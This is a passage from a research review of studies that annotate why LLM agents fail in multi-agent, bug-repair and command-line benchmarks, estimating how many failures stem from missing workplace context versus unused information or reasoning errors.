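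Annotators may also need to look beyond the trajectory. For Who&When, they visited the websites an agent had used, to see whether the information was missing from the site or the agent had failed to retrieve it. Deshpande and colleagues checked nothing outside the recorded run, because the models they wanted to test on the same data would not be able to either. This makes the test fair to the models, but it does not show whether a missing fact was unavailable or the agent failed to find it.

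### Labelling independently and settling disagreements

Ideally, at least two people label each run independently. Zhang and colleagues used a method that takes less work. In the first round, they divided the runs among three experts, so only one person labelled each run. Each expert marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of their labels. In the second round, all three discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, and in the third, each expert checked another's labels. If an expert was sure of a wrong label, the others could therefore catch it only in the third round.

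Even this took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The three *AgentRx* annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 runs, 30 of which they all labelled independently to measure agreement. TRAIL took the longest per run of the three studies, at almost two hours including the checks.

Researchers settle the remaining disagreements in different ways. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used a third annotator to decide between the first two, and discarded the few runs that stayed unresolved. Discarding runs probably doesn't affect all causes of failure equally, because it is often harder to judge whether an agent could have found a fact than whether it made an arithmetic mistake.

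*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues against forcing experts to reach a consensus. Three experts separately judged every step of 289 runs, explained each error they marked and described what the agent should have done. The researchers kept all the answers and ranked the steps by the fraction of experts who had marked them. They think many disagreements are legitimate because experts have different ideas of a good approach. For example, one may expect an agent to search the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code.

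Keeping each annotator's label seems a better basis for estimating a share than using a consensus label, which counts each run as a whole case or none. If two of three annotators attribute a run to private context, the analyst can count it as two-thirds of a case or report a low and a high figure.

### Letting a language model draft the labels

Reading runs takes so long that researchers increasingly use language models for part of the work. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight datasets for diagnosing finished runs. The five labelled only by humans have between 148 and 569 entries each. The largest of the eight has 12,326 entries and combines human and automatic labels.

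In *ReCast*, three models voted on the decisive step in each of 1,496 failed runs. The vote settled 1,112 of them, and people reviewed only the other 384. This focuses human effort on cases where the models disagree, but it doesn't catch mistakes they share. If all three accept an agent's plausible assumption about an unwritten rule, no person will review that run. *SWE-Marathon* used GPT-5.5 to label every failure, including some of GPT-5.5's own.

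People who label runs by reviewing a model's suggestions may choose different labels than they would on their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks. Suggestions from a language model did not make them faster, but did make them more confident, and their labels shifted towards the model's. Grading models against these labels raised scores for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failure labels are probably less subjective, but the same effect could easily occur when people have to choose between two plausible decisive errors.

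A simple precaution is to have annotators give their own answer before they see the model's, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling short texts in several languages. The model still helped by catching some examples that people had missed.

### Knowing when to stop

Open coding ends at saturation, when new runs no longer reveal new kinds of failure. This is a reasonable time to stop adding categories, but the sample may still be too small to estimate how common each one is. Saturation can also come before rare kinds of failure have appeared. A kind that accounts for 2% of failures has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 randomly chosen failed runs, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 150.

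Saturation also applies only to the kinds of work in the sample. *AgentRx* tested this by freezing its categories after the first three groups of tasks and using them unchanged on the 45 runs from other datasets, and they were enough to label all 45. An invalid tool call was the deciding failure in one of the new runs, though in none of the original ones. But most of the new runs involved coding, mathematics or questions answered from the web, so the test can't show whether the categories would suffice for office work that depends on unwritten rules.

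After finalizing the categories, the annotators relabelled the earlier runs. Without this step, the same label could have had different definitions in the first and last weeks.

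## Failures in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al.) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), one of the most widely reused lists of failure modes, drawn from teams of agents. A typical team in the data is ChatDev, in which copies of a language model play the staff of a small software company. One acts as chief executive, one writes the code, and others review and test it.

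Cemri and colleagues built the taxonomy by reading 150 trajectories, a small part of the 1,642 behind their percentages. A language model labelled most of the larger set using the finished codebook, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators. The trajectories came from seven frameworks for running several agents together.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The last column of the table classifies each mode by where the needed information most likely was.

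| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | Unused information |
| Design | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% | Unused information |
| Design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% | Can't tell |
| Design | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the input | 2.8% | Unused information |
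| Design | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Can't tell |
| Misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts over without good reason | 2.2% | Unused information |
| Misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% | Unsought information or private context |
| Misalignment | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% | Reasoning or execution |
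| Misalignment | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.85% | Unused information |
| Misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another tells it | 1.9% | Unused information |
| Misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% | Reasoning or execution |
| Verification | Premature termination | The agents stop before the work is done | 6.2% | Can't tell |
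| Verification | No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all checks | 8.2% | Can't tell |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | The agents check the work and miss the problem | 9.1% | Can't tell |

The percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. One run can have several labels, but each mode counts at most once per run. If the average run had four labels, a mode with 6.8% of the labels would appear in about 27% of the runs. Cemri and colleagues also found the same modes in successful runs, so a run with a label did not necessarily fail.

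### Sorting the fourteen modes

In a team, one agent may lack a fact that another has. When studying learning on the job, it makes most sense to treat the team as a single agent, because the team doesn't need months of experience to learn a fact that one of its members already has. If the fact never reaches the member who needs it, the team has failed to use its own information.

On this reading, six modes with about 21% of the labels mostly involve information that was available but not used. Cemri and colleagues give an example of withholding in which the agent that handles a phone app knows the required username format but doesn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the login keeps failing. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar run from the MAST data in which a team builds a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asks for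 support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester can read messages containing everything it needs, but it adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and those tests pass the next review.

No MAST failure mode is defined as a lack of private context. "Fail to ask for clarification" is the only one where the missing information may lie outside the system. In the paper's example, an agent uses a password where an access token is needed. Logging in with the password is the usual way to get a token, so the agent could probably have worked this out without outside help. The same label would apply if the agent had lacked a rule that only an absent colleague knew.

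Counting every mode in which an agent lacks information when it acts, regardless of who had it before, raises the share from 6.8% to 12.65% of labels. This broader count adds lost history, conversation resets and withheld information. It overestimates missing workplace knowledge because in all three added modes the team had the information during the run, and the remedy is to keep it or pass it on.

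The true share could also be higher than 12.65%, because five failure modes, which account for just over half of the labels, don't show what the agents knew. The most common of these, step repetition, includes both agents that lost track of their work and agents that lacked a fact. For example, an agent that tries the same login ten times may not know that the team moved its passwords to a new system last month.

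The verification modes have the same limitation for a different reason: they record that the agents failed to catch a mistake, but not what caused it. An agent that adds up the shop's "H" orders and then checks its arithmetic has verified the wrong thing, but it wouldn't have learned what "H" means by checking better.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence about what information agents had. It re-examined 95 failed runs from Who&When and the MAST data, and found that a single MAST mode can cover failures with several different origins. It also looked for signs in each trajectory that something was wrong. In 72% of the runs, such signs appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those (roughly 63% of all the runs) no agent acted on them. This fits Greenblatt's view better than Patel's, although a warning doesn't always give an agent enough information to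 fix the problem. For example, "Login failed" suggests that the password is wrong but doesn't supply the right one.

The overall percentages also depend on which frameworks the runs came from. Liu and colleagues analysed 851 runs from a later MAST release (430 from MetaGPT, 256 from ChatDev and 165 from Magentic-One) and found that the mix of failures differed strongly with how the agents communicate. Withheld and ignored information was more common than expected in ChatDev, where each stage hands its work to the next. In MetaGPT, where the agents share a pool of messages, broken specifications and mismatches between reasoning and action stood out.

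It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the communication pattern, because each framework in these 851 runs uses only one. ChatDev also differs from MetaGPT in its prompts, roles and tasks. Liu and colleagues report similar associations in a second dataset they built with all four patterns in one framework, but they deliberately inserted faults into most of those runs. A team with a different mix of frameworks could get a figure for failing to ask that is quite different from 6.8%.

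### System design or the model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how the agents are organised, so better models alone won't remove them. To test this, they changed ChatDev while keeping the same model and 32 programming tasks.

The first change rewrote the agents' role instructions, partly to stop junior agents from ending discussions early, and raised the success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The second changed the workflow so that work could go back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with the review comments. This version reached 40.6%, 15.6 points above the original.

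ChatDev went from 8 successful tasks to 11 and then 13. Treating the original and the best version as independent samples, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −7 to +38 percentage points, so it could be mostly luck. If the improvement is real, it shows that some failures can be fixed without giving the agents new knowledge, long-term memory or a better model. That would be only weak evidence against the idea that missing context is the main obstacle, because the tasks were self-contained programs that required no knowledge of a workplace.

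The experiment can't show that design matters *more* than the model, since it didn't test a better model in the old design. Other results in the paper suggest that the model matters a lot, because the counts for individual failure modes changed greatly when Cemri and colleagues ran different models in the same framework.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) compare models more clearly in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. They applied MAST to 310 trajectories from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations in which an agent has to find the cause of a simulated outage. The agent used the same Codex-based scaffold with three models. On average, it found 75.5% of the causes with Gemini 3 Flash, 28.6% with Kimi K2, and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the model within one design can make a large difference, and so can changing the scaffold around one model, as Zhao and colleagues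 found with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Terminal-Bench.

The weaker models also had more failure modes per failed run, averaging 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. Lost history appeared in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, 7% of Kimi K2's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. Since this mode disappears with a better model, it is unlikely to be one that only workplace experience can fix.

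Sebin and colleagues also compared failed and successful runs, and found step repetition in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps more in its successful runs than in its failed ones. Repetition is often good practice in IT operations, since an engineer may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service has recovered. Step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, may therefore not be a failure in this kind of work.

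Confusingly, they call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all models, but later list it among the problems from which agents can recover. Some of its predictive power also follows almost by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has verified it incorrectly.

Experience should help in IT operations, since engineers learn which services tend to break and which alarms they can ignore. The study provides little information about the failure mode most relevant to this, which is failing to ask for clarification. It describes this mode as a major cause of failure in smaller models, especially Granite and Llama models. Neither is among the three models in the comparison, and the post doesn't report how often those three failed to ask.

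Sebin and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model, for example by adding an agent that keeps summarising the situation for the others. They contrast gains of up to 15.6% from rewriting prompts with gains of up to 53% from such structural changes. However, the 15.6% figure matches the workflow change in ChatDev, while the new role instructions gained 9.4 points. The 53% figure is a best case from a follow-up post by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) on using an automatic MAST annotator to find and fix problems. A summarising agent keeps information from the current run available, so these gains would again come from better use of what the team already had.

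### When another agent has the information

In most of MAST's frameworks, the agents work on one shared task for one user, which may be why withholding information makes up less than 1% of labels. Some newer tests deliberately split the information among agents. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each agent gets the shared facts of a case and a private clue, and the group has to discuss the case before deciding. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) summarizes the results, saying that groups do much worse than a single agent that has all the information. It also describes Silo-Bench, in which agents may exchange enough information and still fail to combine it into the right answer.

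In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own isolated computer, documents and passwords. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and could contact the others only by message. The researchers collected more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and price negotiations. They derived 20 failure modes from these runs. By their own comparison, seven have no equivalent in MAST.

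When the agents work for different employers, it no longer makes sense to treat the team as a single agent. The other agents are more like colleagues or business partners, and the question is whether a given agent could have got the information from them.

An agent that lacks information could often have obtained it. In one legal scenario, the lead agent had to write a memo about conflicting market-share figures. The memo listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided". Two other agents in the lead's directory had these documents, but the lead had contacted no one. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this failure mode "confident false missing", and MAST lacks it. It counts as unsought information because the lead could have messaged those agents to ask for the documents.

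Whether an agent contacted the others depended mostly on the wording of the task. Agents tended to write to their colleagues when the task specified who had which documents, but otherwise often worked alone, even though the directory was available. An agent that had worked with the same colleagues for months would probably know who keeps the expert reports, so some of these cases could belong in the wide share. But a careful newcomer could also get the documents it needed. In another run, the lead noticed that the task referred to eight documents but its folder contained only four, and asked a colleague for the rest.

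Agents can also be wrong about what they can do. In one scenario, only one agent on the team could reach the web. It tried its built-in browsing tool twice, was blocked, and told the others that it had no access. It never tried the shell, which would have worked, and the team failed. In a different run, an agent used the shell and found the answer. As on the machine without sudo, either a note from an earlier job or trying one more command would have helped.

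Sometimes an agent does ask for missing information, and the other agent refuses to give it. A shopping agent wanted to buy eight tents, but the merchant's agent offered only two. A public shipping notice suggested that there were more, so the shopping agent asked how many were in stock. There were 40, but the merchant's agent refused to say, and the shopping agent gave up. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this as noticing a contradiction and failing to act on it.

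The shopper could not access the stock figure, so the figure counts as private context if knowing it would have prevented the failure. The shopper could have learned from experience that this merchant understates its stock, but not how many tents were in the warehouse that day. The narrow share can therefore include facts that an experienced agent would still lack, at least when agents have competing interests.

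The scoring in these scenarios missed many of the problems. The market-share memo scored 0.75 out of 1. A zoning report scored 0.91 although the agent that wrote it never obtained the relevant parts of the zoning law, which the only other agent had. A dataset limited to low-scoring runs would leave out such cases and would probably undercount cases of missing information.

The study still can't show what share of failures comes from missing context, under either a narrow or a wide definition. Shekkizhar and colleagues built every scenario so that no agent could complete it alone, and they relied on automatic tagging for much of the analysis. They say their claims concern which failures occur, not how often.

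### Missing facts behind group mistakes

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates, in which several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Most debates could last up to five rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming, with open-weight models. The debates ended in a wrong answer on 3,543 tasks, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that had more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling, and a debate could have several labels.

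In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to correct an error or settle a disagreement. In 83.4% they reached agreement in a flawed way, for example by accepting the majority's answer without checking it. Only 29 debates, or 0.9%, had the label for poor information sharing, but that figure may understate the role of missing information. Problems with roles or access to information occurred in 12% of the debates, and in 22% the agents had trouble finding evidence or connecting it to the question.

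But supplying evidence reduced failures far more than these labels suggest. Pitre and colleagues compared debates with and without retrieval, which lets agents look up relevant passages. Both conditions used the same questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require combining several facts. Retrieval reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made premature agreement and persistent wrong interpretations less frequent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on the failure rate.

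In many of the debates labelled "premature consensus", the agents probably agreed on a wrong answer because none of them had the facts. The label correctly described the group's behaviour but didn't identify the cause of the error. Labels for misusing evidence didn't help identify it either, since they were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%), although the researchers used different labelling prompts for the two groups.

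The same could be true of many MAST labels. If agents repeat a step, stop too early or approve a wrong result because they lack a fact, supplying that fact might prevent the failure, even though no label records that the fact was missing.

However, the missing facts in HotpotQA and MuSiQue are public, and an agent would rarely need the same ones twice, so they add nothing to the narrow share and probably little to the wide share. The models were also fairly weak, some with as few as 3 billion parameters. A stronger model would already know more of the answers.

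In 13.5% of debates on the six question-answering datasets, a minority of agents started with the correct answer but the group's final answer was wrong. The rate rose with team size, from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven.

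## Failures in software repair and terminal work

Most labelled failures of single agents come from programming, partly because a project's tests make it easy to check whether the work is right. A missing fact is also easier to trace in these runs than in a team's, because no other agent holds part of the answer. An annotator only has to check the task description, the code, the machine and the public documentation.

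Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied failures in bug repair in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, and Zhao and colleagues studied failures in command-line work. Both groups attribute about a quarter of the failures to missing knowledge. But they define missing knowledge differently, and neither figure is the share of failures that workplace experience would have prevented.

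### Repairing reported bugs

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a tool receives a real issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code as it stood when someone filed the issue. The tool must write a patch that passes the project's tests.

Liu and colleagues used the published logs of three tools, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents that choose their own next step, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of finding the code, writing a fix and checking it. OpenHands solved 53% of the tasks, Tools + Claude 49% and Agentless 51%. At least one tool failed on 329 issues, and the researchers drew 150 of these at random. They give the margin of error as 5 percentage points, but a sample of 150 from 329 gives about 6.

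Two annotators wrote a first codebook from 50 OpenHands runs. Four annotators then labelled the 150 issues, with two people on each issue, which took about 620 hours. An issue could have several labels, and the annotators found 342 failures in 25 subcategories.

The subcategories follow the stages of a repair, which are locating the code, writing the fix, then testing and revising it. Agentless made an error locating the code in 51% of the issues it failed to fix. The two agents were more likely to get stuck while testing and revising. For OpenHands, failures at this stage rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones, while failures to locate the code became less common. Not finding the relevant code is the most obvious way to lack context about a codebase, but it doesn't seem to be why the hard tasks were difficult.

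The annotators also wrote down why each failure happened, and Liu and colleagues sorted these reasons into three groups. The last column shows the result of applying the sorting rule for missing information.

| Cause | Approximate share | What it includes | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning | 65% | Matching keywords from the issue, repeating a plan that has failed | Unused information, or reasoning and execution |
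| Knowledge deficiency | 25% | Missing context about the codebase, outdated general knowledge | Unsought information or public knowledge gap |
| Environmental friction | 10% | Failing to set up or run the project's tests, tool errors | Mostly unsought information |

Liu and colleagues blame the failures on deeper flaws in the agents' reasoning, and deny that most come from missing information. They report rounded shares of "cases", which could mean failures or issues, and they don't say how much of the 25% belongs to each of its two parts.

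The paper's example for general knowledge is a task in Django, a web framework. The agent had to pass security settings to psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program. It passed them as command-line arguments, but psql needed them as environment variables. This is a public knowledge gap, or unsought information if the agent could have opened psql's manual. The model may have known the answer, since a second agent running the same model later corrected the mistake.

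Missing codebase context usually led to an incomplete repair. For example, an agent might update only one of several components that have to stay consistent, or change a class but not its parent class. The parent class is in the same repository, so the agent could have read it.

### What experience could have fixed

Missing private context can explain hardly any of these failures, because the agent has the whole codebase and professional developers had already screened out issues with unclear descriptions. The narrow share for bug repair should therefore be close to zero, whatever the 25% contains.

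An unknown part of the 25% belongs in the wide share. Someone who had spent months on Django would know many of the dependencies the agents missed. But cases where the agent had the parent class on screen and ignored it don't belong there, and neither do general facts it would not have needed before. Including the whole 25% is generous, but reasonable as an upper limit for this group.

Adding environmental friction raises the limit to 35%, and I think this step is easier to defend than it sounds.

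In the typical case, an agent can't run the tests of a project such as Django because it calls the wrong test runner or leaves out a configuration file. A developer learns the right command in the first week, and an agent with notes from an earlier job would know it too. It is unclear whether knowing the command would change the result, because an agent can write a correct patch without running the tests.

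The limit could be higher than 35%, because some of the "flawed reasoning" may be unfamiliarity with the code. In one task, a bug report about pylint, a tool that checks Python code, mentioned a "verbose" option. The agent searched for that word, got many matches and edited a file that describes the options. The bug was in three other files, which process command-line arguments. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of superficial matching to flawed reasoning, and a careful newcomer could have found the right files by following the code. But someone who had worked on pylint for a month would probably have gone straight to them. If a tenth of the reasoning failures were like this, the limit would rise by 6.5 points.

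Extra information may also help. The three tools did best on the shortest issue descriptions and worse as descriptions approached 500 tokens (roughly 400 words), but improved again on the longest ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that long descriptions often include error logs, code and steps to follow, which make up for the problem being harder. This is only a correlation, and the bugs that people describe at length may differ in other ways.

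### Small fixes that no agent found

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) covers a much wider range of agents on the same 500 tasks. It analyses 9,374 runs by 19 agents, using 14 models up to Claude Opus 4.5. Fifty-five of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Twelve of these are surprising because the accepted fix changes at most ten lines in a single file, and human reviewers estimated that each would take under an hour.

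Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches with the accepted one for each of the twelve failures. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. They attribute ten of the failures to poor architectural judgment, one to abandoning a correct fix, and only one to missing domain knowledge about commands in the typesetting language TeX.

Their main example comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library. On high-resolution screens, it doubles a figure's resolution and stores the original value separately. Saving a figure kept the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The accepted fix adds three lines to the saving code. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that handle display.

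This looks like a reasoning failure, since the agent had the relevant facts. But a Matplotlib maintainer would probably know that the display code doubles the value on purpose, so part of what the authors call judgment may be familiarity with the code. In another of the twelve cases, the maintainers adopted a different design from the fix proposed in the issue. If nothing in the code pointed to that design, either this case comes closest of the twelve to a failure caused by missing private context, or the task was defective.

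Agents that read more before editing also tended to do better. Across the 19 agents, the correlation between how late an agent made its first edit and how many tasks it solved was 0.68. This fits the idea that the necessary information was in the code, although stronger models may be more inclined to read first.

### Working from the command line

Each Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, an isolated copy of a computer and a set of tests. Zhao and colleagues started with 3,843 completed runs. To compare systems fairly, they kept only the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations of model and scaffold had attempted. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. About 71% of the final data came from runs that others had already published.

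The analysis excluded runs that timed out or broke off, which may have removed some runs in which agents got stuck because they were missing a fact. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then read each complete trajectory and decided the final labels.

The table gives their root causes for the decisive errors, with the likely class of each.

| Root cause | Share | Definition | Likely class |
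|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 30.7% | Acts on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | Unsought or unused information |
| Specification neglect | 14.9% | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | Unused information |
| Output misreading | 4.4% | Misinterprets output or an error message | Unused information |
| Ignored signal | 4.1% | Continues despite evidence against its assumption | Unused information |
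| Premature action | 3.7% | Acts before basic checks | Unsought information |
| Knowledge gap | 24.0% | Lacks knowledge of a subject, tool or programming interface | Public knowledge gap or unsought information |
| Capability limitation | 8.8% | Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out wrongly | Reasoning or execution |
| Environment blocker | 8.8% | Meets an external obstacle | Can't tell |
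| Other | 0.6% | Fits none of the above | Can't tell |

The three causes that clearly involve unused information add up to 23.4%. The two largest causes, false premises and knowledge gaps, are also the hardest to classify.

### The missing sudo command, step by step

In Zhao and colleagues' example of a false premise, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and control who could use it.

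1. It tries to create the folder with sudo. The output says that sudo was not found.
2. It writes that it seems to lack sudo privileges. It then runs a combined command that creates the folder without sudo and, if that works, uses sudo to create a user group. The output again says that sudo was not found.
3. It concludes that it isn't allowed to create /srv/shared and tries a temporary folder instead, again adding a sudo command. It gets the same message.
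4. After another failed attempt, it builds the folder inside its home directory and sets the permissions there. A final check shows that the folder belongs to root, the administrator account.

The second command in step 2 could run only if the first had succeeded. Since the error came from sudo, the agent had already created /srv/shared when it decided that it couldn't. The final check shows that the agent also had administrator rights all along.

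The message in step 1 already contained the fact the agent needed, so under the sorting rule this failure counts as unused information. "Output misreading" would describe the error at least as well as "false premise". Experience with the machine from an earlier job might have helped, but the agent saw the same message several times, so the failure is weak evidence that it needed that experience.

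The run in which GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder is a better example of a failure that experience could have prevented, because nothing contradicted its assumption at the time. An agent that had worked on the project before might have known where the folder was. The missing location counts as unsought information, since GPT-5 could have checked it with one short command.

### From 24% to 55%

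Missing private context should cause almost no failures on Terminal-Bench either. The agent has no colleagues who know unwritten rules, and there was no earlier work for it to miss. It would lack access to information it needs mainly in defective tasks, such as Anthropic's example, in which a script had to be saved in a particular place that the task didn't specify. Zhao and colleagues have no category for such tasks, so an annotator would probably record the failure as a false assumption about the location.

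The most cautious upper limit for the wide share counts only knowledge gaps and comes to 24.0%. This probably overestimates what experience would prevent. The runs cover 16 categories of task, far more than most people meet in one job, so many of the missing facts might never come up again. An agent with a terminal can also look up how to use many tools. But the figure leaves out false premises, and anyone who used the same machine every day would know some of the facts behind them.

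Adding every false premise raises the figure to 54.7%. A supporter of Patel could argue that this figure is the right one, since an employee who knows the machines and projects no longer has to guess about them. Terminal-Bench gives each run a fresh environment, so its agents cannot have that knowledge.

But the wide share shouldn't include every false-premise failure, and the sudo run is one that doesn't belong there. Other false premises concern the task itself, and the instruction may already contain the correct information. Zhao and colleagues tested this indirectly by having another model watch partial runs for signs of failure. When they gave it the main requirements as well as the task's name, the proportion of false-premise failures it detected rose from 15% to 32%. So at least some of these premises conflicted with requirements the agent already had. The increase doesn't show how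 many, because the requirements also improved detection of competence failures.

The wide share rises by about 3 points for every 10% of the false premises that experience would have prevented. If experience would have prevented a fifth of the false premises and all the knowledge gaps, the total would be about 30%. Including premature actions would raise the maximum to 58.4%, but acting without checking is a habit that knowing more about a workplace doesn't necessarily change.

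Agents' behavior after mistakes fits Greenblatt's view better than Patel's. Failed and successful runs produced visible error signals about equally often, in 72% and 74% of cases. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal, compared with only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap is expected, because runs often succeed by responding to an error. Still, many agents that failed had a warning and didn't act on it.

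The shares also vary with the scaffold. Errors involving misused information account for 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures under OpenHands and 80% under another scaffold, Terminus 2, although the model had learned the same facts in training. With an average of only 56 failures per system, chance may explain some of the difference, but a percentage like 24.0% reflects more than the model's knowledge.

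### Why another study finds only 5–8%

*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller knowledge gap. Its 2,000 tasks span ten programming languages and include bug fixes, new features, performance improvements and deployment. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled a sample of 600 failed runs from each of three models.

Misinterpreted requirements accounted for 30–34% of the failures, depending on the model, and incomplete solutions or side effects for 29–42%. Gaps in technical knowledge accounted for only 5–8%. The three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also appear in Zhao and colleagues' data, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain much of the difference from 24.0%.

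Definitions explain more of the difference between the figures. Xu and colleagues' category for misinterpreted requirements includes failures to understand a system's dependencies, data flow or architecture, some of which Liu and colleagues would count as missing codebase context. The 5–8% is therefore comparable only to the general-knowledge part of Liu and colleagues' 25%, and suggests that this part is fairly small.

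The figure may be too low, because a model that doesn't know a fact often won't notice that a run lacked it. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged its own failures, and attributed a smaller share of them to knowledge gaps (4.7%) than it did for the other two models. But the agents had no network access to look things up, which should have made knowledge gaps more common. For work inside an existing codebase, roughly 5–8% of failures plausibly come from missing general facts. Command-line tasks involve a wider range of specialist tools and subjects, so a higher figure there isn't surprising.

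### Do newer models fail for the same reasons?

Studies from the second half of 2026 cover newer models, and most failures in them still occur when the agent has access to the information it needs. It is impossible to tell whether the share of failures caused by missing knowledge has changed, because most of the newer codebooks have no category for it. For example, *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed runs into five types of behaviour. One of them, "wrong or incomplete fix", could have almost any cause.

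Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models released or updated between July and September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. In their 61 tasks, a simulated user adds requirements in stages and reports problems. The models completed 469 of 732 runs. The researchers reviewed all 263 failures and labelled each with the earliest mistake that explained the outcome.

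| Primary cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour or programming interface | 70 | 26.6% |
| Code that doesn't build or run | 69 | 26.2% |
| Working code not connected to what the user runs | 57 | 21.7% |
| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 | 14.8% |
| Stated requirement left out | 13 | 4.9% |
| Earlier feature broken | 13 | 4.9% |
| Relevant code not found | 1 | 0.4% |
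| Nothing relevant implemented | 1 | 0.4% |

By the end of a run, the user has normally stated every requirement that the software doesn't yet meet, so private context can't explain many of these failures. The study does show that withholding a requirement has a large effect. For requirements that depended on new information from the user, only 1 of 956 checks found the feature already working before the user mentioned it. After the user asked for it, agents got it working at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases.

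Even when the agents received the full list of requirements at the start of a single session, they failed most runs, completing only 40.3%. They did better when the requirements arrived in stages, but they also had more sessions to work in, so the comparison doesn't show that giving all the requirements at once is harmful.

Knowledge of the codebase may still have mattered. On the nine tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of the failures involved parts of the program that handled shared data inconsistently, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models completed. A maintainer would probably know which parts have to change together. The agents could have worked this out from the code, so these cases count as unsought or unused information, but some might belong in the wide share.

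Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on this point in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and extracted the factual claims from the models' reasoning. Another agent then checked these claims against the task description, the original code and any library documentation.

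Of the 188 incorrect patches, 127 (68%) traced to a claim by the agent that these sources contradicted. In one case, the agent believed the existing code handled every numbered email field, but it handled only the first two. Agents were wrong in 13.5% of their claims about how the original code worked, compared with 5.5% of their claims about what the task required.

An agent could have checked any of these 127 errors, so private context can explain few of them. Failures caused by an unwritten rule would mostly be among the other 61 patches, because the available sources couldn't contradict a false belief about such a rule. But the result also makes 35% seem a less reliable limit on the wide share for bug repair, because someone who had worked on the code for months would hold fewer false beliefs about it. To know how many of the 127 to include in that share, we would need to know whether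 the agent had already read the relevant lines and misunderstood them.

*LoLBench* (2026), which uses long development proposals for large software systems, reports that incomplete context across modules was the main failure mode of the 28 agents it tested. "Context" here means other parts of the same codebase, so the finding doesn't clearly support Patel. The researchers also attributed more failures to trouble locating code under the Codex scaffold than under Claude Code with the same models, which suggests that better searching could prevent some of them.

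*CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software with a visual interface. In 59 of 84 sampled failures, the agent had not obtained some relevant evidence. The labels overlap and include mistakes that the agent later corrected, so 59 is not the number of runs that failed for this reason.

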